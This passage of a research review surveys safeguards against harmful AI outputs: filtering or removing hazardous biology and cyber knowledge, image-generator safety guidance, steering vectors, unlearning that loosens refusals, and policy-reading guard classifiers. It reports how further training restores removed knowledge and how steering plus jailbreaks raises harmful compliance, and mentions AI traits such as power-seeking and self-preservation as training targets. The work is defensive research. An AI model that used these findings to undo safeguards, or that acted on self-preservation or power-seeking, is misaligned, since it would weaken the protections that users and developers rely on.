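A developer can instead filter the subject out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A looser version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase of training, and kept about half of them. Filtering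 increased the compute used for training by less than 1%.

The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than a model trained on everything, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on about 300 million tokens of the material they had filtered out, and their resistance to relearning it lasted more than ten times longer than that of models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid Circuit Breaker, the answer-suppressing method from the previous section.

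The study also exposed a weakness in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model can score well above chance (25%) without knowing any biology. The filtered models scored somewhat above chance on multiple-choice questions, but no better than chance when O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and checked which answer the model rated most likely. A score of 35% or 40% after removal may therefore partly reflect skill at taking tests, and a score of 25% may mean that the method damaged that skill too.

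Filtering removes knowledge but does not change how the model behaves. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. Circuit Breaker prevented this because it disrupts how the model processes any text on the subject, including text in the prompt. The two safeguards complement each other, but no combination held up when the model was both trained further and given such a passage.

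The other drawback is that filtering removes harmless text. Only 44% of what the hazardous-biology filter flags is hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The model is never trained on the rest, much of which is presumably science.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues worked on an alternative in which the model learns every subject but stores the chosen one in a part that the developer can later delete. The idea goes back to *Gradient Routing* (2024), which used 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to steer learning into a small part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's loss, or prediction error, was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on general text.

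The newer method sets aside a few parameters in every layer and handles training text in three ways:

- Text labeled as the target subject changes only the parameters set aside.
- Text known to be about something else trains the model with those parameters switched off, so that it learns to do without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

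Shilov and colleagues tested this on biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. In the three neighboring subjects, the model's loss was between those of the two filters, and even the weak filter did worse there than no filter. Their method also slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as training with 5% less computing power would.

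The researchers measured durability by how much further training, on a mix of biology and other text, each model needed to match the biology performance of a model with nothing removed. RMU took 13 million tokens of biology text to undo, the weak filter took 85 million, and the strict filter and the new method took 92 million each.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters have specialized in biology, unlabeled text about biology also tends to change them more than it changes the other parameters. In a test with bilingual children's stories, the researchers trained a model with a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, left unlabeled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens.

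The models were very small, and encyclopedia articles on biology are a mild stand-in for weapons knowledge. The method also has to be used from the start of pretraining, so it can't help with existing models.

### Removal from current models

A method called REX moves knowledge of a subject out of the existing parts of a finished model and into new, removable ones. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it on three open *mixture-of-experts* models released in 2026. Each layer of these models has 128 or 256 small components called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token.

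REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that text on the dangerous subject uses more than general text does. Further training then sends text on that subject to the new experts and keeps other text away from them. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to clean up any knowledge of the subject that remains elsewhere in the model. In Qwen3.5, the deletion lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the cleanup caused a larger drop, to 32.4%.

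The larger benefit appears after further training. Jin and colleagues trained every model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life sciences excluded. With REX, they tried deleting the experts both before this training, as when a user retrains a published model, and after it, which only the developer can do. The table shows WMDP scores on the subject removed.

| Model and subject | Original | RMU, before → after training | REX, before training | REX, deleted first, then trained | REX, trained first, then deleted |
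|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.5% → 40.6% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 35.7% → 51.2% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 26.8% → 35.7% | 29.4% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

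The paper's headline results, in the last column, are much better than RMU's. The second-to-last column is more relevant for a model that strangers can download and retrain. In that column, REX still beats RMU in most cases, but biology scores rise back above 55%, and the two methods are level on cybersecurity in Gemma 4. REX is therefore most useful to a developer who finishes all training before release.

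Removing biology also damaged neighboring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the MMLU score. In Intern-S2, accuracy in these subjects was 68.2% after REX, compared with 85.8% after the RMU cleanup alone. The near absence of damage after the cleanup alone was a sign that the removal was shallow. The cleanup had lowered the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, but ordinary training brought it back to 81.0%, so the knowledge had evidently still been there.

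However, damaging neighboring subjects doesn't guarantee lasting removal. In Gemma 4, RMU lowered accuracy in those subjects to about 60%, as REX did, but the RMU model's biology score rebounded much further than that of the REX model trained before deletion.

Removing one subject can weaken a model's performance in another that seems unrelated. Using REX to remove cybersecurity knowledge lowered Gemma 4's score on grade-school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later training reversed most of the drop.

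Papers on newer methods still report low scores immediately after removal. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) reports results close to chance on WMDP, including its chemistry questions, with a smaller loss in MMLU scores than aggressive unlearning methods cause. Given how far RMU's scores rebounded, such results are weak evidence of how long the removal will last.

### Several subjects at once

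A developer who removes knowledge by subject will probably want to remove more than one. The developer then needs to know whether removing one subject weakens the model's knowledge of others, and whether the side effects add up with each removal.

The evidence from large models is only partial. Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity together, lowering MMLU by one or two points, but the effects of their method don't last. Jin and colleagues removed the two in separate runs, and their main results give each model's WMDP score only for the subject that was removed. In Qwen3.5, removing biology lowered MMLU by 5.2 points and removing cybersecurity lowered it by 1.7. Removing both would lower it by 6.9 points if the losses added up, but the drop could be smaller if the two removals damage some of the same knowledge, or larger if they interfere with each other.

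The best evidence comes from smaller models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model. After one training run, the developer can switch each module on or off separately, giving 16 combinations. Data filtering would require a separate training run for each combination.

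The *compute ratio* measures a model's knowledge. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. By this measure, the modular model nearly matched the ordinary one on general text, and it matched separately filtered models on the subjects it kept and those it lost. Its performance on virology was the same whether the other three modules were on or off, so removing one of these subjects did not noticeably weaken another.

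Whether the subjects stay independent depends on the method. The researchers also trained a separate low-rank adapter, a small add-on to a finished model, for each subject. One adapter at a time worked about as well as a module, but performance fell in every subject when all four were active.

To see whether performance losses accumulate, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. The compute ratio on the remaining stories stayed at about 0.88, so the method reduced performance, but by no more with 20 topics than with 4. Removal became slightly less complete. The total amount of text on removable topics was the same each time, so 20 topics meant less text on each. A developer who adds new subjects to the list would remove more text overall, and might lose more performance. Story topics such as "Alien Encounters"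 are also easier to separate from each other than virology is from medicine.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more of the removed subjects and were harder to retrain on them, with little change in what they kept. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model predicts virology text mostly through general language skill, which remains after removal, while a large model has learned more that is specific to virology. They did not test how well the modules work after a developer trains the model to follow instructions.

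Separate modules would let a company give each user only the dangerous knowledge their work requires, which a single module for all dangerous knowledge would not allow. A vaccine laboratory could get a model with the virology module switched on and the cybersecurity module switched off, and a team that defends computer networks could get the reverse.

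## When does protection against one harm weaken protection against another?

Protection against one harm is most likely to weaken protection against another when the two safeguards act on the same activations. Roland and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving each removable subject its own parameters. Steering vectors lack this separation because they change activations that the model also uses for other purposes. In image generators, steering away from one harm sometimes slightly increased another, and steering away from many harms at once gave much weaker protection against some of them. In language models, the best-documented problem is that changes aimed at one behavior also weaken refusal in general.

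### How safety guidance works in an image generator

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies *safety guidance*, which makes an image generator avoid harmful content without retraining. Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open diffusion model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over many steps (50 in these tests). At each step, the model predicts which part of the current image z is noise and removes some of that noise.

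The model makes this prediction once with the user's prompt and once without a prompt. If ε is the predicted noise, the difference

g_p = ε(z, prompt) − ε(z)

is the *prompt guidance*, which pulls the image toward what the user asked for. Safety guidance adds a prediction in which a list of harmful keywords, such as "nudity" and "blood", replaces the prompt:

g_h = ε(z, harmful keywords) − ε(z)

This difference points toward images of the listed harms, so the safeguard pushes each step away from it while still following the prompt.

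Safe Latent Diffusion, the main safeguard in the study, has a standard list of 20 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. It joins all the keywords into one text and computes a single harmful direction, which makes it a general-purpose intervention. The same method becomes harm-specific when it uses keywords from only one category.

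### Matching, mismatched and combined directions

Xiang and colleagues tried both versions on 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones. They checked the images from the sexual prompts with a nudity detector and those from the violent prompts with a broader classifier of harmful images. The table shows changes from the unguided model in percentage points.

| Steering away from | Harmful rate, sexual prompts | Harmful rate, violent prompts | Change, sexual prompts | Change, violent prompts |
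|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% | −64.0 | −26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% | −7.8 | −46.6 |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | +5.2 | −18.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% | −2.6 | −34.2 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% | −61.4 | −32.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | −18.4 | −39.2 |

The matching direction worked best in both columns. On sexual prompts, the hate direction increased harm by 5.2 points, and the other mismatched directions had little effect. On violent prompts, every mismatched direction reduced harm, including the hate direction, which reduced it by 18.2 points. Whether protection carries over therefore depends on the pair of harms.

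Some of the protection against violence probably came from the keywords. The standard list includes "weapons", which fits violence as well as illegal activity. When the researchers used only the phrase "illegal activity", the harmful rate on violent prompts was 34.6% instead of 18.6%. Using the names of two other categories, hate and sexual content, gave rates of 34.6% and 34.8%. These similar rates suggest a general effect, which could come from something the harms share or simply from disrupting the image. Testing a random direction would have helped distinguish these explanations, since a random vector nearly halved the harmful rate of one image generator in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*

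Combining categories strengthened protection in some cases and weakened it in others. Adding hate to sexual content only slightly weakened protection on sexual prompts, and the pair did better on violent prompts than either category alone. Combining all seven categories kept 84% of the violence direction's benefit on violent prompts, but only 29% of the sexual-content direction's benefit on sexual prompts. The standard word list has many words related to violence, such as "brutality", "cruelty" and "blood", and few about sex, so the combined direction probably represents violence more than sex. A developer who tested this general safeguard only on violent prompts would miss how much less it protects against sexual content.

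### Opposed directions and dilution

Xiang and colleagues describe two ways harms can conflict. First, if the directions for hate and sexual content are partly opposed, moving away from hateful images means moving toward sexual ones. Second, if a safeguard merges several directions, the parts that differ can cancel out, which weakens the push against each harm.

To show that safety directions for different categories can oppose each other, the researchers reduced the directions to three dimensions with principal component analysis and plotted them. Some of the arrows pointed in opposite directions, and their arrangement changed from step to step. The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the directions. This removes what the directions have in common, so what remains must point different ways even if the original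 directions were quite similar.

To measure dilution, they calculated how much of each category's direction remains in the combined direction. Their formula simplifies to the cosine similarity between the two directions. On sexual prompts, this similarity was notably low for the sexual direction, which fits the weak protection in the last row of the table.

The researchers repeated the test with other keywords, a newer image generator and another safeguard, SAFREE. SAFREE removes the part associated with harmful words from the numbers that represent the prompt. The table shows how often sexual prompts produced harmful images.

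| Test | No guidance | Away from hate | Away from sexual content | Away from both | Away from all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category names as the only keywords | 67.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 42.9% |
| 42 detailed keywords | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Combining categories diluted protection every time. With SAFREE, combining all seven removed nearly all of the protection against sexual images. The increase from steering away from hate is less certain, because it disappeared with the detailed keywords and in Stable Diffusion 3. A rise of about five points is also close to what chance could produce with 500 prompts, and the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 all share one baseline. The finding that a mismatched direction may give no protection is more dependable.

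### Choosing one category at each step

To fix this, Xiang and colleagues compute a separate direction for each category. At every step, the safeguard finds the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with the prompt guidance and steers away from that category alone. The choice can change as the image forms. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o assign each prompt to a category before generation began. The table shows harmful rates on four benchmarks.

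| Benchmark | No safeguard | All categories at once | GPT-4o chooses once | New choice at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | not tested | 3.9% |

Choosing at each step gave the lowest rate on every benchmark and barely changed the quality of images from harmless prompts. Choosing once was less reliable, and on Unsafe Diffusion it did worse than combining all the categories. The researchers attribute this partly to GPT-4o misclassifying ambiguous prompts. Specific directions can therefore do worse than a general one when the system often picks the wrong category.

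The largest gain, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, also depended heavily on the standard keywords. When the researchers replaced these with synonyms, the combined direction's harmful rate fell from 25.2% to 14.8%. Choosing one category at each step then gave 10.6%, an advantage of only 4.2 points. Much of the general safeguard's apparent disadvantage therefore came from poorly chosen keywords.

Choosing at each step is also slower, because each category needs its own noise prediction. Generating an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0. A version for SAFREE added almost no time but helped less, lowering the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench from 41.5% to 37.5%.

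### Does the same conflict occur in language models?

Safeguards that make a language model refuse are less likely to conflict than safeguards that change an image. The vectors that Joad and colleagues built for different harms all pushed the model toward the same response, refusal. Conflict is more plausible when a vector changes the content of the answer, as in Ghosh and colleagues' category-wise steering. But they tested each vector only on its own category, so their results don't show whether it weakens protection against other harms.

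*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) suggests that adapting to each input can help with text as well. In LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images, steering a middle layer with the same refusal direction for every query left an average harmful response rate of 36.6%, compared with 13.1% when the direction was adapted to each query. The choice of unsafe examples used to build the direction mattered little, so the advantage probably came from adapting to the query in general rather than from matching its harm category.

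Siu and colleagues tested side effects more broadly. The final version of their benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas of behavior. They used five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to reduce hallucination (making things up), reduce bias or remove refusal, and then measured how the other behaviors changed. The table gives the typical size of each side effect in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the share of the squared change that was for the worse.

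| Behavior affected | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias | Removing refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) | – |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 (52%) | 3.2 (72%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | – | 2.8 (88%) |
| Social behavior, such as flattery | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) | 12.9 (99%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) | 0.9 (93%) |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) | 6.6 (30%) |
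| Moral judgment | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) | 9.7 (92%) |

Most of the change was for the worse, but the protective interventions barely affected refusal on average. This effect may have been small because the harmful requests came without jailbreaks, and the unsteered models complied with fewer than 5% of them. It may also have been small because the steering against bias was weak, closing less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

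Individual cases were more serious. Steering Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given made the model comply with some harmful requests, show more open bias and do worse on moral questions. This happened even with conditional steering, which acts only on matching prompts. Safeguards that sound closely related can also work against each other. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias (relying on stereotypes to answer questions) could increase explicit bias (agreeing with toxic statements). In a separate experiment, steering improved Llama's moral judgment by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods also increased both kinds of bias.

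Siu and colleagues limited the side effects but did not eliminate them. By default, they discarded any vector that changed the model's predictions too much on everyday instructions. Without this filter, steering often worked better on refusal and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled. Conditional steering recovered much of the loss, except for bias, where the prompts looked so ordinary that the trigger fired too often.

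The researchers hypothesize that a model stores many concepts in overlapping directions, so moving it along one inevitably moves it along others. The study also can't show whether specific harm categories conflict. Hallucination isn't a harm category, and the researchers removed hate speech from the refusal data because it overlapped with bias, so they never tested, for example, whether a hate speech vector weakens protection against malware.

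### Steering vectors that disturb refusal

Steering vectors change refusal much more when an attacker also uses a jailbreak. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They didn't design any of these vectors to affect refusal. Without a jailbreak, the rate of harmful responses typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

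A trait's effect was hard to predict from its meaning but could be predicted from the direction of its vector. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it lowered the harmful rate, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 under one of the jailbreaks. The researchers found no relationship in the smallest model.

One of these vectors pushes a model toward opposing LGBTQ rights. Adding it made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A developer might want to subtract it to make a model less hostile. If subtracting the vector has the opposite effect to adding it, as the overall pattern suggests, the model would also become more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects.

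Removing the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction shrank the change in harmful rate by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. One likely reason is that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. Another is that later layers can recreate the removed part.

In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, Li and Kasneci (2026) got much better results by searching for the direction to remove instead of taking it from earlier work. The search adjusts this direction until the steered model is at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. It must also keep the steering's intended effect close to the original without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average harmful rates for three traits (power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to accept correction) across six jailbreaks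 and unmodified requests.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked against three jailbreaks not used in the search. The vectors kept 88% of their intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. Refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious rose to at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered model's rate.

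The search needed both its limit on refusals of harmless requests and its limit on the steering effect. In a test on Llama, dropping the first limit raised such refusals by 13.2 points, and dropping both raised them by 50.4 points. Removing more than one direction didn't help overall. Removing two lowered the harmful rate in the smaller Qwen model slightly further, but the vector lost more than half of its intended effect.

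So a steering vector can change one behavior without weakening refusal, at least for these traits. Li and Kasneci didn't test vectors for harm categories, and the intended effect of those vectors may be harder to separate from refusal. A developer with a dozen category vectors would also have to correct each one and then test them together.

### Loosening one category can loosen others

A developer may also want a model to refuse less in one area. A company that tests computer security, for instance, needs answers that an ordinary chatbot would refuse to give. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal can fall in one domain without falling in others. They measured refusal in seven domains, using Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

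Loosening refusals on cybersecurity had fairly narrow effects. Refusals in that domain fell from 67% to 6% in Mistral and from 93% to 10% in Qwen. The largest side effect in Mistral was on "safety", a broad domain drawn from four public benchmarks, where refusals fell from 94% to 64%. In Qwen, refusals on "safety" fell only from 98% to 91%.

Loosening the safety domain did much more damage. Each cell in the table lists, in order, the original refusal rate, the rate after the change, and the rate for a version trained with a small set of *retain data*, meaning examples from the other domains that the model should still refuse, along with some harmless requests.

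| Domain | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% → 36.6% → 40.9% | 98.0% → 18.3% → 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% → 10.0% → 69.5% | 93.0% → 13.0% → 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% → 39.5% → 56.5% | 100% → 62.0% → 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% → 96.5% → 94.0% | 100% → 71.0% → 83.0% |
| Medical and legal advice | 45.8% → 16.7% → 26.0% | 41.7% → 33.3% → 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% → 9.5% → 18.0% | 32.0% → 25.0% → 25.0% |
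| Sensitive content | 22.8% → 16.7% → 33.3% | 35.0% → 7.0% → 12.3% |

Loosening refusals about safety removed most refusals about cybersecurity in both models, but loosening refusals about cybersecurity left most safety refusals in place. Son and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, though theirs was between refusing unsafe requests and refusing unanswerable ones rather than between categories of harm.

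Retain data largely restored cybersecurity refusals in Mistral but was less effective in several other cases. Bias refusals in Mistral recovered only 17 of the 57 points they had lost, and those in Qwen recovered 8 of 38. Mushtaq and colleagues' conclusion that retain data can largely restore refusal in the affected domains therefore overstates several of their results. Recovery was more complete with another training method in the study, which brought bias refusals in Mistral back to 96%. Retain data also covers only the domains that a developer thinks to include.

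The researchers then looked for a way to predict the spread from the original model's activations. In layer 5 of Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to activations for safety prompts, while the safety vector was similar to activations for all the other domains. These similarities match where refusals fell after each change. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer could check the similarities before loosening a category and use them to choose the retain data.

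The evidence for such a forecast is weak because it is a correlation at one layer with only two targets. The breadth of the categories could also explain the correlation. A domain that draws on four general benchmarks probably contains requests resembling those in every other domain, so training on it would affect them all. Cybersecurity is narrower and has its own vocabulary. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to loosen protection in several equally narrow categories and compare how much each change affects the other categories.

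## Which approach covers harms that nobody anticipated?

Researchers can't directly test whether a safeguard covers a harm that nobody anticipated, because writing the test requires thinking of the harm. They instead test easier cases, such as harms that were missing from the safeguard's training data. General safeguards catch some of these harms, but often far fewer than standard evaluations suggest. A guard classifier that reads written rules can cover a new harm without retraining, but only after somebody has noticed the harm and described it.

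### Three ways a harm can be new

Take a guard classifier that a developer trained on malware and hate speech. A harm can be new to it in three ways:

- The harm is well known but missing from the training data, as self-harm would be here.
- The content is familiar but the rule is new. The guard may recognize gambling perfectly well, and the operator has only now decided to ban it.
- Nobody has thought of the harm, so it appears in no dataset, taxonomy or policy.

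Tests with a held-out category measure only how a safeguard handles known harms missing from its training data. They probably overstate how well it would handle unforeseen harms, because a category that researchers already list tends to resemble the others on the list. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) also separate unfamiliar policies from unfamiliar content in *UNIGUARD*, their study of a small guard classifier. They tested the classifier on new policies and new input formats, and make no claim about entirely new kinds of harm.

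### Leaving a known harm out of training

The most direct test is to train a probe on every category of harm except one, then measure how well it detects the missing one. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) ran this test on Falcon-Mamba, a language model with a different internal design from most chatbots. They report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

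A probe carried over from Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.00 when each of the 14 BeaverTails categories was left out in turn. This is weak evidence that the probe covers unanticipated harms, because the harmful and harmless prompts in that test are so easy to tell apart that a probe might do it from style alone.

XSTest is harder because its harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones. When each of its eight categories was left out of training in turn, Falcon-Mamba's own probe averaged 0.95 on the missing category, with a low of 0.78 on discrimination. Several XSTest categories are types of wording, such as homonyms and figurative language, so leaving one out tests a new phrasing more than a new harm. Discrimination, however, is a type of harm, and Zhang and colleagues' unlearned model also failed on it in subtle ways.

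AUROC doesn't show how many harmful prompts a safeguard would catch in use, because that depends on the threshold. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore also set a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. On a harm category absent from the data, a direction estimated from a few labeled prompts caught 62.8% of the harmful ones. A direction estimated from many labeled prompts in another model, then mapped into the target model, caught 74.2%, which still left about a quarter undetected. The mapped direction had no advantage on familiar categories, so plentiful data seems to matter most for unfamiliar harms.

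Leaving out one category still gives the probe other examples from the same dataset, written in the same style. When *Geometry-Lite* (2026) left out all of BeaverTails, five detection methods averaged only 0.73 to 0.77. The study used different models from Bosco and Srinivasan's, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap between their results.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) also trained probes on 18 datasets, leaving out one whole dataset at a time. The datasets covered harmless prompts and four families of malicious ones: harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in material the model reads, and attempts to extract hidden information. When he left out HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, his standard probe for Llama 3.1 8B classified only 43% of its prompts correctly, although the training data still included another collection of harmful requests. Reading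 the activation at a later token raised the figure to 65%.

In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested older image classifiers built for one kind of harm. NudeNet, a nudity detector, had zero accuracy on images of hanging, weapons, cigarettes, gunmen and violence. This is unsurprising, but it shows how little a narrow safeguard protects against harms outside its category.

They then tested their own guard, which they had trained on nine kinds of unsafe image, on eight categories they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. It did about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and much better than two other specialized guards. However, the training data already had a category for weapons and substance abuse, which covers guns and cocaine, and one for disasters and emergencies, which probably included fires, so gambling and cults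 are better examples of new harms.

Every model in the comparison also received a written policy and four text descriptions of examples, so the experiment tested whether a guard can follow a new definition as much as whether it generalizes without one. The larger guard, with 8 billion parameters, improved with up to four examples and got worse with more. The smaller one, with 2 billion, kept using the categories from its training even when the prompt defined new ones.

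### Giving a general classifier new rules

A guard that reads its policy at run time is a third option besides specific and general safeguards. The developer trains one guard on many harms, and the operator specifies in writing which ones to look for. Covering a new harm takes a paragraph of text, whereas a harm-specific classifier needs a new dataset and another training run. Constitutional classifiers also start from written rules, but the developer has to turn a new rule into training examples before the classifier can apply it.

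The guard is useful only if it follows the policy it is given, and training can weaken that ability. Piao and colleagues trained an image model under one of their five policies and tested it under all five. The table gives accuracy for the loosest policy, under which every image is safe. The other columns give F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flags that were correct (100 is perfect).

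| Training | Loosest policy | Second | Third | Fourth | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Example answers, loosest policy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example answers, strictest policy | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Rewards, strictest policy | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model trained on the loosest policy labeled every image safe, whichever policy it was given. This is an extreme case because its training data contained no unsafe labels. Training on the strictest policy did less damage than the paper's summary suggests. It lowered the scores for the two loosest policies by about seven points and one point, and slightly raised the scores for the other two.

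More worryingly, training helped little overall. In the paper's comparison of finished guards, the best trained one scored 49.43 across the five policies, and the untrained model scored 48.68. Training on example answers for the strictest policy raised the average slightly more, to about 52 in the table above, but most of the gain came on that same policy. QwenGuard, an existing guard trained on a fixed taxonomy, scored 84.57 on its own benchmark but only 32.76 on the paper's. It had also lost much of its ability to answer ordinary questions about images. The paper's benchmark has only 62 pairs of images, so small differences between models mean little.

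To address this problem, *SingGuard* trains a guard model on the same content relabeled under edited rules. An edit might widen a rule, or add an exemption that makes an unsafe example safe. The guard can't get such examples right by memorizing which content is bad, so it has to read the rule. On a test with changing rules, accuracy rose from 64.65% for the starting model to 74.15% for the trained guard, using the mode that reasons through the rules one by one. The guard still misjudged about one case in four.

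Pham and colleagues tested what kind of training helps. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats: a prompt, a response, a conversation, and records of one or more AI agents at work. They then trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters to give matching internal representations to different versions of the same case. None of this data contained a policy. In another experiment, they added examples with policies from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, one of their three test benchmarks.

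| Guard | ATBench (agent records) | PolicyGuardBench (agent records with a policy) | DynaBench (conversations with a policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| Trained on several formats | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| Trained on several formats and on policies | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialist | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |

Most of the improvement on the two policy benchmarks came without any training on policies, so the original guard's F1 of 4.26 probably reflects trouble with the format more than an inability to follow rules. Training on policies raised the score on PolicyGuardBench, the source of those policies, but barely changed the other two scores. The guard seems to have learned those particular rules, or similar ones, rather than a general skill at following rules.

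F1 is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cases are unsafe. If half of them are, a guard that flags everything scores 67.

These guards can shorten the time between noticing a harm and blocking it, but someone still has to notice the harm first. An operator could add a final rule against anything else that would seriously hurt people. The guard would then have to judge what counts as serious harm.

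### One broad principle or many detailed ones

Developers face a similar choice when they train the chatbot itself. Kundu and colleagues studied this choice using constitutional AI, a method that replaces human ratings with ratings based on written principles. A feedback model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These comparisons are used to train a *preference model*, which scores answers, and the scores serve as the reward for training the chatbot.

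The researchers first wrote specific principles against five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. They then wrote a general set, nine phrasings of the idea that the AI should do what is best for humanity. The general set named none of the five traits, but under some of its phrasings, the AI was to put humanity's interests before its own, which comes close to ruling out self-preservation.

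In one comparison, Kundu and colleagues changed only the principles and kept the questions and answers the same. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did poorly on insistence on identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity.

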